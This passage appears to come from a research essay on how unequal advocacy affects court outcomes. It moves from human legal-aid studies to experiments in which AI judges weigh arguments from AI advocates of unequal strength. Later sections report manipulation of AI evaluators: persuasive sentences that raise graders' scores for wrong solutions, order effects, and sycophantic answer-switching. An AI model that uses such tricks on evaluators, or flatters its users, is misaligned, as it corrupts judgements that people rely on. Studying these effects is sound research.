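None of these figures separates the effect of a good lawyer from that of a powerful client. Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, measured lawyers and clients separately, using 4,736 votes that judges cast in federal appeals between 1997 and 2002. They rated each legal team on the number of lawyers, the arguing lawyer's previous appeals in these courts, and whether that lawyer had attended one of fifteen elite law schools. They rated clients on a seven-step scale from individuals up to the federal government.

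Stronger clients had more experienced lawyers. The median lawyer arguing for the federal government had 19 appeals on record, compared with five for the median lawyer arguing for a large corporation.

Szmer and colleagues then compared appellants whose legal team was much better than the opponent's with appellants whose team was much worse (one standard deviation above and below the average difference). The better-represented appellants were eight percentage points more likely to get a judge's vote. The difference fell to four points when the analysis also accounted for the kind of client on each side, so about half of the apparent benefit of good lawyers reflected the kind of client who hired them.

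The client had a larger effect than the lawyer. An otherwise typical appellant had a 45% chance of winning a judge's vote against a small business and a 34% chance against the federal government. But in cases that did not involve the federal government, better lawyers raised the chance of winning a vote by eight percentage points, even after the adjustment for clients.

Those eight points are the closest this literature comes to an estimate for two communities with unequal advocates. The contest models would predict a much larger effect from a large difference in spending, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Law school and team size are crude measures of how well someone argued a particular case, which usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. But good lawyers may attract or choose good cases, which would make it look larger. It is also unknown whether the gap between a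 strong and a weak AI advocate would resemble the gap between two qualified lawyers.

When Szmer and colleagues entered the three measures separately in their main analysis, team size and law school had an effect, but the lawyer's experience had no detectable effect, even though Galanter's theory suggests it should matter most. They suggest that larger teams can do more research and are better at anticipating counterarguments. A community could enlarge a team of AI advocates just by paying for more copies.

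They also interviewed more than 60 judges of these courts. Virtually all agreed that good lawyers are an important reason why parties win, and one said that "effective advocacy definitely makes a difference on outcomes". Several trusted government lawyers more than their opponents, partly because those lawyers will point out arguments on both sides. Repeat play can therefore help a court reach the right answer, since a party that expects to return has a reason not to mislead it. But the same trust would put an honest newcomer at a disadvantage. These are also only the judges' impressions, and a judge may not know whether a good brief was persuasive because it was well argued or because it was right.

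### Courts where the weaker side does better

The Israeli High Court of Justice hears complaints against public agencies. A petition costs about $100, the procedure is simple, and petitioners don't need a lawyer. The court also has a reputation for protecting ordinary people. Dotan (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, examined its files for every second year from 1986 to 1994, including cases that ended without a ruling. He compared 267 petitions from companies and business associations with 517 from people in typically disadvantaged groups, such as prisoners, immigrants, disabled people and welfare recipients.

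| Petitioners who got all or part of what they asked for | Businesses | Disadvantaged groups |
|---|---|---|
| In cases the court decided | 25.6% | 9.9% |
| In cases that ended out of court | 65.5% | 69.5% |
| In all cases with a clear result | 51.8% | 40.4% |

The gap between businesses and disadvantaged groups is much narrower over all cases than in published rulings alone, where businesses appear to do two and a half times as well. This is because most successful petitioners got what they wanted through a settlement, and disadvantaged groups did at least as well as businesses in settlements.

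Disadvantaged petitioners with a lawyer succeeded 58.6% of the time, more often than businesses did, while those without one succeeded 27.5% of the time. Dotan attributes their weaker record to a lack of resources for lawyers. If so, a cheap and informal procedure did not remove the need for an advocate. But people with promising cases find it easier to get a lawyer, so some of the 31-point difference may be due to stronger cases rather than the lawyers' work.

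The gap also depends on the mix of cases. Immigrants succeeded 60.5% of the time and prisoners 31.7%. Leaving prisoners out of Dotan's figures raises the success rate of the remaining disadvantaged petitioners to 45.2% and shrinks the gap with businesses from 11 points to between six and seven. Prisoners may succeed less often because they argue badly or because their complaints are weaker. Every petition was against a public agency, so the study does not show what happens when a business and a poor person face each other.

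Dotan reports that Stacia Haynie found that "have nots" succeeded more often than other groups in the Philippine Supreme Court. Haynie attributed this to the court's concern for social stability and its own legitimacy. *Haves Versus Have Nots in State Supreme Courts* found that the design of the court system, the supply of legal resources and public preferences all influence which disputes between unequal parties American state supreme courts hear and who wins them.

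Professional advocacy can even hurt the client. Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, describes research by Karyl Kinsey and Loretta Stalans on tax audits, where high-status taxpayers who sent a representative did worse than they would have done alone. Auditors have wide discretion and rely on the taxpayer's good faith, and the auditors had less trust in high-status taxpayers who hired a professional.

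The size of the advantage therefore depends on the tribunal, and a designer has some control over it. But a court that favours the weaker side is not necessarily more accurate. Haynie's explanation is about keeping the peace, which is closer to the aim of reaching verdicts that losers can accept than to the aim of accuracy.

### Why a win record cannot show the cause

Win records leave out the cases that never reach a judge. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that parties tend to settle when both can predict the result, so the cases that reach judgment are mostly close ones. If both sides have the same amount at stake, each will win about half of them, whichever side the court favors.

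Suppose years of skilful argument have persuaded the adjudicator to adopt Port Sabine's reading of "interfere". Communities whose complaints used to succeed will now drop them or settle for less. The complaints that still go to a hearing will be close under the new reading, and Port Sabine will still win about half of them. An auditor who checked its win rate would find nothing unusual, even though Port Sabine had gained a great deal.

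Unequal stakes make the win record of the party that cares more about the rule look better than its chances in a typical case. That party will settle its doubtful cases and win most of the rest, as Port Sabine did when it fought only the complaints about a faint hum.

The federal government's record shows signs of this kind of selection. In the analysis by Szmer and colleagues, the federal government was about 36 percentage points more likely than other appellants to get a judge's vote, while appellants facing the government were only about seven points less likely to get one. Adjusting for lawyer quality barely changed either figure. The government chooses which appeals to bring but not which ones to face, and many of the judges said that it screens its cases carefully. One thought that screening probably mattered more than the quality of argument. Other powerful parties had no detectable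 advantage as appellants when the federal government was not involved.

Government lawyers may screen appeals for reasons other than shaping the rules. Lempert notes that they have more possible appeals than time and would naturally drop the weak ones, while private lawyers usually earn the same fee whether or not an appeal succeeds.

Stronger parties may also deserve to win more often. Lempert imagines businesses that win 90% of their debt claims when 95% of the claims are valid. Despite their impressive record, they would be winning less often than they should. As in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's example, a win rate means little unless one knows the merits of the cases. A party may also win but receive little of what it asked for. Lempert cites a study of small-claims courts by Neil Vidmar, in which businesses had no advantage over individuals once he counted only judgments that gave them at least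 half of what they asked for.

A stronger party may win more often because judges share its views. In *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties*, Sheehan, Mishler and Songer compared ten categories of litigants before the US Supreme Court and found that those with more resources were not consistently more successful. Szmer and colleagues report that much of the advantage that did appear went away after an adjustment for the justices' ideology. In the courts of appeals, however, the effects of both clients and lawyers remained after such an adjustment. An AI adjudicator trained mostly on the writing of people in places like Port Sabine might share their outlook, and their wins could look just like the result of better advocacy.

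Repeat play is also hard to separate from wealth. Lempert complains that most studies label whole classes of party, such as businesses, as repeat players without checking how often each one goes to court. Kathryn Hendley and her colleagues measured this for Russian companies and found no consistent effect, though they studied how the companies handled disputes, not whether they won. Lempert adds that a one-shotter can gain much of the benefit of experience by hiring a lawyer who is a repeat player, though the lawyer may settle on terms that suit the lawyer better than the client.

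Statistical adjustments can correct only for measured differences between cases, and nobody has a good measure of a case's merits. Assigning lawyers by lottery avoids this problem because the cases with and without a better advocate will then be equally strong on average.

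## Experiments on legal representation and trial procedure

In 1993, Philadelphia began assigning lawyers to murder defendants by something close to a lottery, and researchers have run similar lotteries for tenants and for people claiming unemployment benefits.

### Lawyers for tenants in New York

Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, studied Manhattan's Housing Court, where most cases are attempts to evict tenants for unpaid rent. In 1993, an estimated 98% of landlords in the city's Housing Court had a lawyer, compared with 12% of tenants. Project staff approached poor tenants in the queue at the clerk's office, and a legal aid lawyer checked that they faced eviction and could benefit from help. The project then used numbered envelopes to determine which 134 tenants would be offered a volunteer lawyer and which 134 would be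 turned away.

| | Offered a lawyer | Turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant defaulted or failed to appear | 16% | 28% |
| Court gave judgment against the tenant | 32% | 52% |
| Someone filed a motion after judgment | 13% | 29% |
| Average length of the case | 111 days | 82 days |

These figures probably understate what a lawyer can do, because only 56% of the tenants in the first column got one, and 4% of those in the second column found one on their own. In the article's best-known figures, 22% of tenants who had a lawyer had a judgment against them, compared with 51% of those who did not. The 20-point gap in the table is safer evidence, because each tenant's column depended only on the envelopes.

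The volunteers came mostly from corporate law firms and knew little about housing law, though legal aid staff supervised them closely. According to those staff, the lawyers worked out how much rent the tenant really owed, negotiated time to pay, pressed the welfare office for money it should have paid, and claimed rent reductions where the landlord had neglected repairs. A tenant who wins that way probably deserved to win, but nobody checked the judgments against the merits. Seron and colleagues call the effect "independent of the merits", meaning that the lottery gave both groups equally good cases, not that lawyers won cases their clients deserved to lose.

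Some of the benefit may have come from more tenants attending their hearings. If tenants who miss a hearing nearly always lose, the 12-point fall in defaults could explain more than half of the 20-point fall in judgments. Lowmoor is unlikely to miss its hearing, so it would have less to gain in this way.

### Little or no effect in Massachusetts

In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) ran a similar lottery with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run law office whose work they rated highly. The students represented people at unemployment benefit hearings, held after the worker or the employer appealed an official's first ruling. Of the 207 people who called for help, the office offered representation to 78, chosen by the lottery.

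Claimants with an offer of representation won 76% of the time and those without one 72%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the analysis Greiner and Pattanayak trust most, the 95% interval for the effect runs from a loss of six percentage points to a gain of nine. The offer increased the average time to a decision from 37 days to 53, and a worker whom the official had wrongly refused went without benefits during that wait.

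In the trial, more than 90% of the claimants who were offered representation had a representative at the hearing, but so did about 39% of the others, who had found one elsewhere. The offer therefore changed whether a claimant had a representative only about half the time. Greiner and Pattanayak's estimate of the effect of actually having a representative had an interval from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, an interval they describe as useless.

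They suggest several reasons why the students made so little difference. One is that people who find a telephone number and ask for help may be unusually capable or have unusually good cases. Claimants who appealed without an offer won 65% of the time, compared with 47% for the state as a whole. Another is that these hearings leave less for an advocate to do. An official has already collected the documents, and the judge is the first to question each witness. Some judges didn't read the parties' written arguments until they had drafted their decisions. The issues were also fairly simple, usually whether the worker had left or lost the job for a good reason.

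Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, compared two levels of legal help in 184 eviction cases in a Massachusetts Housing Court. They offered some tenants a legal aid lawyer for the whole case and referred the others to a programme that provided a lawyer for the day. Both groups were equally likely to keep their homes, according to *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. This may be because the lawyers for the day were good. J-PAL also notes that the court's housing specialists led forceful mediation sessions and its judges encouraged settlement, which may have left the lawyers less room to influence the result.

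The same researchers ran a companion trial in a Massachusetts District Court and got a very different result. About two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, against about one-third of those who had only been shown how to fill in the court's forms. Greiner and colleagues contrast the District Court, which sent the parties into the hallway to negotiate and rarely used mediation, with the Housing Court, whose specialists told the parties what was likely to happen and could investigate for themselves. The legal aid office in the District Court trial also sought out tenants and screened their cases, so it may have found those a lawyer could help most.

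### Better and worse lawyers in Philadelphia

When two communities each have an advocate, the closer comparison is between having a better or worse lawyer, rather than between having a lawyer and having none. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) measured the effect of a better lawyer using the cases of 3,157 people charged with murder in Philadelphia between 1994 and 2005. For defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer, a clerk assigned every fifth case to the public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. Assignment by rotation isn't strictly random, but the defendants in the two groups had similar backgrounds and criminal records.

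Many defendants changed lawyers, often because the public defenders had a conflict of interest, so Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by their first assignment. Of the defendants first assigned to private lawyers, 26.2% received life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those first assigned to public defenders, a gap of 6.7 points. Being first assigned to a public defender raised the chance of being represented by one by only 44 points, so they scaled up the gap. This gives a reduction in the chance of a life sentence of about 6.7 ÷ 0.44, or 15 points. After adjustments for the defendants' records and charges, the reduction was 16 points, or 62%.

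Public defenders also cut the time their clients could expect to spend in prison by 2.6 years, or 24%. The estimated 19% fall in murder convictions is less certain, because without the adjustments it is about half as large and could be due to chance. About four in five defendants were convicted of at least one charge, whichever kind of lawyer they had.

Public defenders had far more resources than appointed lawyers. Each public defender case had two salaried lawyers, with investigators and social workers as needed, and the office had some money of its own for experts. An appointed lawyer received a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court, and had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert. Lawyers typically spent 436 hours on federal cases where the death penalty was possible but prosecutors did not seek it. A $2,000 fee for that much work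 comes to less than $5 an hour.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from bargaining. Clients of public defenders were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty to at least some charges. Anderson and Heaton interpret this to mean that the defenders persuaded clients to accept lesser charges, while clients of appointed lawyers more often went to trial and risked a life sentence without much improving their chance of acquittal. An adjudicator that weighed every argument perfectly would not remove this kind of advantage, because if Lowmoor's advocate can't tell a good settlement from a bad one, Lowmoor is harmed before the hearing begins.

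Anderson and Heaton also analysed their data ignoring how the lawyers had been assigned, using the statistical adjustments that most earlier research relied on. The effect on murder convictions disappeared, and the effect on life sentences shrank to five percentage points. The way clients were sorted between lawyers had hidden most of the lawyers' effect, so the adjusted estimates from the federal courts of appeals could be too low as well as too high.

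Two other studies of random assignment in criminal cases found smaller differences. Anderson and Heaton report that Radha Iyengar found that public defenders in federal courts reduced expected sentences by 16% relative to appointed lawyers, who earn an hourly wage there, compared with 31% in Philadelphia. David Abrams and Albert Yoon found that each extra year of experience reduced sentences by 1.7% among lawyers in one public defender's office in Nevada. Szmer and colleagues detected no effect of experience in the appeals they examined, perhaps because the lawyers chose their cases or because appeals reward different skills.

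### Why the effects range from large to none

| | Comparison group | Role of the court | Effect of more or better help |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York tenants | 4% had a lawyer | Judges known for helping unrepresented people | Judgments against tenants fell from 52% to 32% |
| Massachusetts benefit claimants | About 39% had a representative | Official gathered documents, judge asked questions first | Wins rose from 72% to 76%, which could be chance |
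| Massachusetts Housing Court tenants | Lawyer for the day | Specialist led mediation and could investigate | No difference in keeping the home |
| Philadelphia murder defendants | Lawyer on a flat fee | Prosecution and defence built their own cases | Life sentences fell by 62% |

The results differ partly because the comparison groups had different amounts of help. The effect was large where tenants would otherwise have had almost nobody, and undetectable where they would have had a lawyer for the day. If the same holds for communities, getting a basic advocate would help Lowmoor more than going from a basic advocate to an excellent one. The Philadelphia results are a reason not to rely on this too heavily, because every defendant there had a qualified lawyer and the quality of the lawyer still mattered a great deal.

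A sympathetic judge is not enough to close the gap. The New York court deliberately assigned the study's cases to three judges known for fairness and for helping people without lawyers, and tenants offered a lawyer still did far better. A judge can explain the rules to an unrepresented tenant without ever learning that the welfare office owes the tenant money. The unemployment hearings went further than sympathetic judging, because the state collected the evidence and led the questioning.

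Legal complexity probably matters too. New York's rent controls and welfare rules gave lawyers more possible arguments than a dispute about why someone lost a job. But the law was complicated in both Massachusetts eviction trials, and full representation helped in only one, so complexity can't be the whole explanation.

The trials provide less evidence about the effect of the opponent's lawyer. Nearly all New York landlords had a lawyer and every murder defendant faced a prosecutor, so the large effects occurred against professional opposition. Employers at the unemployment hearings could also bring lawyers. The Harvard students sometimes had the claimant ask the employer for its file, because a request from a representative might prompt the employer to hire a lawyer. No trial varied the strength of the advocates on both sides, which would be needed to separate the effect of having a good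 advocate from the effect of having a better one than the opponent.

### Who should look for the facts

Thibaut and Walker's *Procedural Justice* (1975) brings together laboratory experiments that staged the same dispute under different procedures. Students took part and then rated the hearing. Winners and losers alike tended to find it fairer when each side had its own advocate than when the court's investigator ran the case. People might therefore be less willing to accept an adjudicator that did all the investigating itself, even if it made fewer mistakes.

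Thibaut and Walker's group also let law students buy facts about a case one at a time. Students who represented a party with a weak case kept buying for longer than those who worked for the court, as one would expect from the economic argument for partisans. The extra effort reduced accuracy, because the judge then saw a more evenly balanced set of facts than the case contained.

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) tested which procedure uncovers a fact that one party wants to hide. Party-led questioning revealed more when the opponent had a clue about the fact, but questioning by the judge worked better when only the party hiding it knew about it.

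If Lowmoor knows that Port Sabine's stations recorded something on a particular night, its advocate can ask for the readings. If Lowmoor doesn't know that the stations exist, the adjudicator has to ask for them. But these experiments gave the two sides similar abilities, and an advocate who doesn't know how to follow up a clue may be no better off than one who has none.

### AI help for lawyers

Cheap AI assistance could give a poor community much of what a rich one buys from lawyers. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders marked the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made everyone much faster but improved quality only slightly and not on every task. Where it improved quality, the weakest students gained most, which narrowed the gap between them and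 the stronger students.

Better tools then produced larger gains. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) gave 127 law students six tasks to complete without AI, with o1-preview (an early reasoning model from OpenAI), or with Vincent AI (a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers). Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity substantially on most tasks. Work done with o1-preview had deeper analysis but also more invented material, while work done with Vincent AI had about as little invented material as work done without AI. Two communities that both have AI could therefore still bring unequal work to the adjudicator if their tools differ.

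Both trials used models that are now far out of date, and graders marked documents instead of deciding disputes. Both trials also gave everyone in the same group the same tool. That is a good way to test whether AI evens out human skill, but rich and poor communities would not necessarily buy the same AI. As models do more of the work, the choice of system may matter more and the lawyer's skill less.

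TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* argues that AI may increase the advantage of repeat players and wealthy litigants. Its main example is the advocate Neal Katyal, who has argued 54 cases in the US Supreme Court. Katyal says that he prepared for one of them with a custom AI system trained on every question the justices had asked in 25 years, and that it predicted a way to win over the Chief Justice. This is one winning advocate's account of his own preparation, so it is weak evidence that the system affected the result.

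The blog's more general point is that advocates can learn far more about a judge from public records than the judge can learn about them. An AI adjudicator could reduce that imbalance by keeping a record of every advocate. But if its rulings are public, Port Sabine can train a system on them and rehearse its arguments against that system. Lowmoor would have access to the same rulings but might not be able to afford to do this.

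### From individual clients to communities

The experiments on representation show that help with a case can change its result, which win records could not establish. The size of the effect is harder to apply to Lowmoor and Port Sabine. Most of the experiments helped a poor individual against a landlord, an employer or the state. None gave the richer side an even better lawyer, and a community that already has forty measuring stations might gain little from one. The cases also depended mainly on facts, entitlements and bargaining, so they provide little evidence about whether a better advocate could change what a rule means.

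Communities would also have time to respond to each other. New York later introduced free lawyers for poor tenants across the city, one area at a time. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, using court data from 2016 to 2019, found that tenants who gained lawyers received fewer eviction warrants and smaller money judgments. But landlords could adjust, and Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, found that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years of the programme's arrival.

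A lottery among 268 tenants could not have shown that response, because landlords had no reason to change their rents for so few cases. Port Sabine would have a reason to respond if every small community gained a capable advocate. It might hire a stronger advocate itself, or settle earlier and put more of its demands into trade agreements that the adjudicator never sees.

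## Experiments with AI judges and unequal AI advocates

An AI judge can decide the same case thousands of times with no memory of earlier runs. Researchers can therefore change the advocates on both sides while keeping the case the same, which no human court allows.

The closest test comes from legal scholar Oisin Suttle and computer scientist David Lillis. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), they measured how often 20 AI judges sided with the stronger of two AI advocates.

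### Fifteen hard cases and four advocates

They used 15 real appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. A split decision suggests that competent lawyers could reach either result, so these cases are more like the dispute over what "interfere" means than the dispute over where the speech came from.

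OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro acted as the advocates. Suttle and Lillis chose them because early trials had suggested that some were more persuasive than others. Each advocate received a summary of the facts and the central legal question, and wrote five arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case. It then repeated this with a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. Each advocate wrote 300 arguments, for a total of 1,200.

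The judges ranged from small models that anyone can download to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most models appeared twice, once with more reasoning before answering and once with less. Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 trials. For each trial, they randomly selected a case, one argument for each side by different advocates, and the order in which the judge would read the arguments. The judge then named the party that should win.

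The random draw gave every advocate the better and the worse side of a case about equally often, so an advocate that won well over half its trials must have won the extra ones through its arguments. Both advocates worked from the same facts, so the experiment measures the effects of skill and framing but not of better evidence, which Port Sabine's forty measuring stations would provide as a further advantage.

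### How often the stronger advocate won

A judge is persuadable, in Suttle and Lillis's sense, to the extent that its decisions change with the identity of the advocates. For any two advocates,

persuadability = (difference between their numbers of wins) / (2 × number of trials)

The value is the stronger advocate's win rate minus 0.5, so it is 0 if each advocate wins half the trials and 0.5 if the stronger advocate wins them all. If the stronger advocate wins 105 of 116 trials, or about 91%, the value is 0.405. No judge produced a value higher than 0.405.

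Persuadability, averaged over all six pairs of advocates, ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across judges. The stronger advocate in a typical pair therefore won between 58% and 70% of the time. In each judge's most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. OpenAI released those two models about eighteen months apart, so a community that kept using an old advocate could soon face a gap this large.

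The lowest scores are slightly too high because persuadability can't be negative, so random variation biases it upwards. A judge that decided by coin toss would score about 0.04 with 100 trials for each pair. Even so, every judge favoured some advocates by more than chance could explain.

Suppose a judge decides some disputes on the case alone and gives the rest to the better advocate. The better advocate would win 58% of all disputes if the judge decided 16% of them this second way, and 70% if the judge decided 40% that way. Swapping the two sides' advocates would then change a side's chance of winning by 16 to 40 percentage points.

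That is far more than the eight-point gap between well and badly represented appellants in the US federal courts of appeals. But this doesn't show that AI judges are easier to sway than human ones, because the federal study included many appeals with a fairly clear answer, which no advocate was likely to change, while Suttle and Lillis used only cases that had divided the court. They had no human judges for comparison, and they say that such a test would need senior lawyers and judges rather than paid survey respondents.

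Hard cases also have no agreed answer, so nobody can say how many of the stronger advocate's extra wins were mistakes. Some may have been better decisions, made because the judge heard a better argument.

### Independent judgement or confusion

A judge may have a low score because it formed its own view of the case and kept to it, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and its choice is close to random. Only the first kind of judge would make a usable adjudicator, but both can have the same score.

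To tell them apart, Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide the cases without any arguments, then showed it a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side it had ruled against. A judge with a view of its own should usually keep it, while a confused judge should follow whatever it has just read. In a separate test, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

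| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate, all pairs | Stronger advocate's win rate, most unequal pair | Judge changed its answer after a one-sided argument | Judge changed its answer when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 76% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 85% | 82% | 27% |
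| Mistral Small | 62% | 72% | 75% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 63% | 82% | 58% |

(The win rates come from the trials in which the advocates had not seen the real lawyers' arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood in for Gemini 3 Pro in the last two columns, because Google had withdrawn the older model.)

GPT-5 nano, a small model that Suttle and Lillis ran with minimal reasoning, changed its answer 82% of the time after reading one argument, which suggests it had hardly any view of its own. Its win rates are the lowest in the table, but they are therefore weak evidence of independence. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 have similar win rates for a better reason, since they usually kept their original answer. Averaged over all the advocates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one party in 13 of the 15 cases. DeepSeek-chat seems to have been good at recognising the stronger argument and then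 followed it almost every time.

Reversing the order of the parties changed between 11% and 58% of outcomes, depending on the judge, although the order had no legal relevance. Seven of the 20 set-ups consistently favoured one position, and five of those seven favoured the party that appeared second.

Some of these reversals are random, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided cases without arguments, it gave its usual answer 92% of the time. A judge that consistent will give two different answers between 8% and 15% of the time when asked the same question twice, so Gemini's 11% may have nothing to do with order. GPT-5 nano gave its usual answer 72% of the time, which would explain a reversal rate of at most about 40%, well short of its 58%.

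Other research has found that order affects more capable models less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight AI judges on a general grading task. Reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from a very small model and 12% to 15% from versions of MiniMax, a much stronger model. Sensitivity to order makes an adjudicator less reliable, but it helps the richer community only if the rules let a party choose when to speak.

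Suttle and Lillis found a different weakness when they reminded the judge of its own earlier answer before showing it the opposing argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then changed its answer 55% of the time, up from 11%, while GPT-5.1 became slightly less likely to change. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users. A hearing with two advocates largely avoids this problem because there is no single user to agree with. The problem could return if the adjudicator sent the losing side a draft ruling and invited objections, and the community with the more persistent advocate would have the most to gain.

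### What the judges responded to

A strong advocate may win by raising a point the other side missed, or by putting the same points more convincingly. To distinguish these, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write a second set of arguments after reading what the real lawyers had argued. If GPT-4o had been losing because it missed points, reading the lawyers' arguments should have closed much of the gap.

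It closed very little of the gap. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never by more than chance could explain. Suttle and Lillis then had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself before four judges, with only one copy having seen the real arguments. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, but only the 68% was clearly more than chance. A list of the best available arguments would therefore help Lowmoor's advocate a little but leave most of its disadvantage in place. The rest of the gap is not necessarily just style, since a stronger model may also reason better about the same points.

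There is some evidence that the judges were responding to law. Language models have learned more about American law than Irish law, and the choice of advocate mattered more in the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the difference between jurisdictions was clearly more than chance in only 13. A new set of rules shared between communities would have little case law for a model to learn from, so the Irish results may better indicate how an adjudicator would behave at first.

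The AI judges' preferences only partly matched those of human readers. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair on the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, which is little better than chance, so their ratings can't establish that the AI judges were wrong about GPT-4o.

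As judges, all four versions of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, tended to side with the advocate who made more separate points, by as much as 59% to 41%, while Gemini 3 Pro favored the advocate who made fewer. An advocate could discover such a preference by rehearsing with the adjudicator's model.

Arguments that relied mainly on a rule's wording also did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis warn against reading this as advice, because advocates might appeal to a rule's purpose only when the wording is against them.

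Phrasing can improve a judge's opinion of an argument even when it adds no substance. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 14 AI models solutions to mathematics problems, with deliberate errors in the solutions, and asked for scores from 0 to 5. They then added a persuasive sentence to each solution and asked for a new score. The sentence could be flattery, a plea about hard circumstances, a mention of an expert who had approved the work, or a claim that the grader had accepted similar reasoning before.

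All 14 graders gave higher scores to some of the wrong solutions. The largest average increase was 8%, when GPT-3.5's score for one set of competition problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was affected least, but some of its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. For the four graders that Hwang and colleagues examined most closely, the claim about past decisions worked in 22 of 24 tests and the plea for pity in only seven. Combining several techniques increased the effect, and warning the grader about persuasion reduced but did not eliminate it.

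The shifts in score were small, and the models are now old. But unlike the hard legal cases, the experiment used solutions that were wrong however their authors described them, so the increases were errors. The most effective technique would also be hard to forbid in a court. An adjudicator is supposed to decide like cases alike, so Port Sabine's advocate may legitimately say that a ruling in its favour would follow earlier decisions. The adjudicator would have to check whether that was true.

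Human judges can also test an argument by questioning the advocate. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) had AI models imitate individual justices at oral hearings, and all of them struggled to challenge deliberately provocative advocates. An adjudicator that can't challenge advocates would lack one of the ways courts expose a weak case argued by a strong advocate.

### Small edges over many rulings

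Port Sabine might barely notice a 58% chance of winning a single dispute, but over many disputes the same edge makes it likely to win more often than it loses. The table assumes that the disputes are independent and that each side would have an even chance with equal advocates.

| Number of disputes | Chance of winning most of them at 58% each | Chance of winning most of them at 70% each |
|---|---|---|
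| 1 | 58% | 70% |
| 5 | 65% | 84% |
| 21 | 77% | 97% |
| 101 | 95% | over 99% |

Port Sabine's share of the wins doesn't grow. At 58%, it would expect to win about 12 of 21 disputes, which is hard to distinguish from luck because a community with no advantage would win 12 or more about a third of the time. Lowmoor and its neighbours could therefore lose most of their disputes with Port Sabine for years before they had good evidence from the record that its advocate was the reason.

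Assuming that each dispute would be a toss-up exaggerates the effect if most disputes have a clear answer. Assuming independence is reasonable for disputes about unrelated facts, but not when 21 disputes depend on the meaning of the same word. If the adjudicator decides what "interfere" means in the first dispute and keeps to that definition, whoever wins that ruling has an advantage in all the others. Port Sabine would then have a 58% chance of gaining that advantage, and a higher chance if it could arrange for the first dispute to be about a faint hum.

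### Newer models and clearer rules

The strongest judges in Suttle and Lillis's experiment date from late 2025, and their developers have since released better ones. A better judge might be harder to sway, but communities would also have better advocates, and the gap between the advocates is what matters. Tests on other recent models have addressed different questions, though some of the results are relevant.

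When a rule settles the matter, good models can follow it even if one side argues against it. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 61 US federal judges had to decide which of two states' laws applied to a car accident. Only one of the states capped damages. The judges read a memorandum from each side and chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. GPT-5 read the same papers and chose correctly in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors.

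In every run, one side argued for the wrong law, and that side never won when GPT-5 was the judge. But Posner and Saran did not vary how well each side argued, so their results don't show whether a much better advocate could have changed the outcome. They also question what counts as "correct". The human judges were reluctant to apply the cap, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured woman, and one of the two legal tests arguably gave them room to avoid it.

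In an earlier experiment on sympathy, Posner and Saran (2026, *Judge AI*) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided. The human judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of an unsympathetic defendant, although his character was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o mostly followed precedent, but Llama 4 Scout and one version of GPT-4.1 did respond to sympathy. So AI judges are not more impressionable than human judges in every respect, though being swayed by sympathy for a defendant is different from being swayed by his lawyer's skill.

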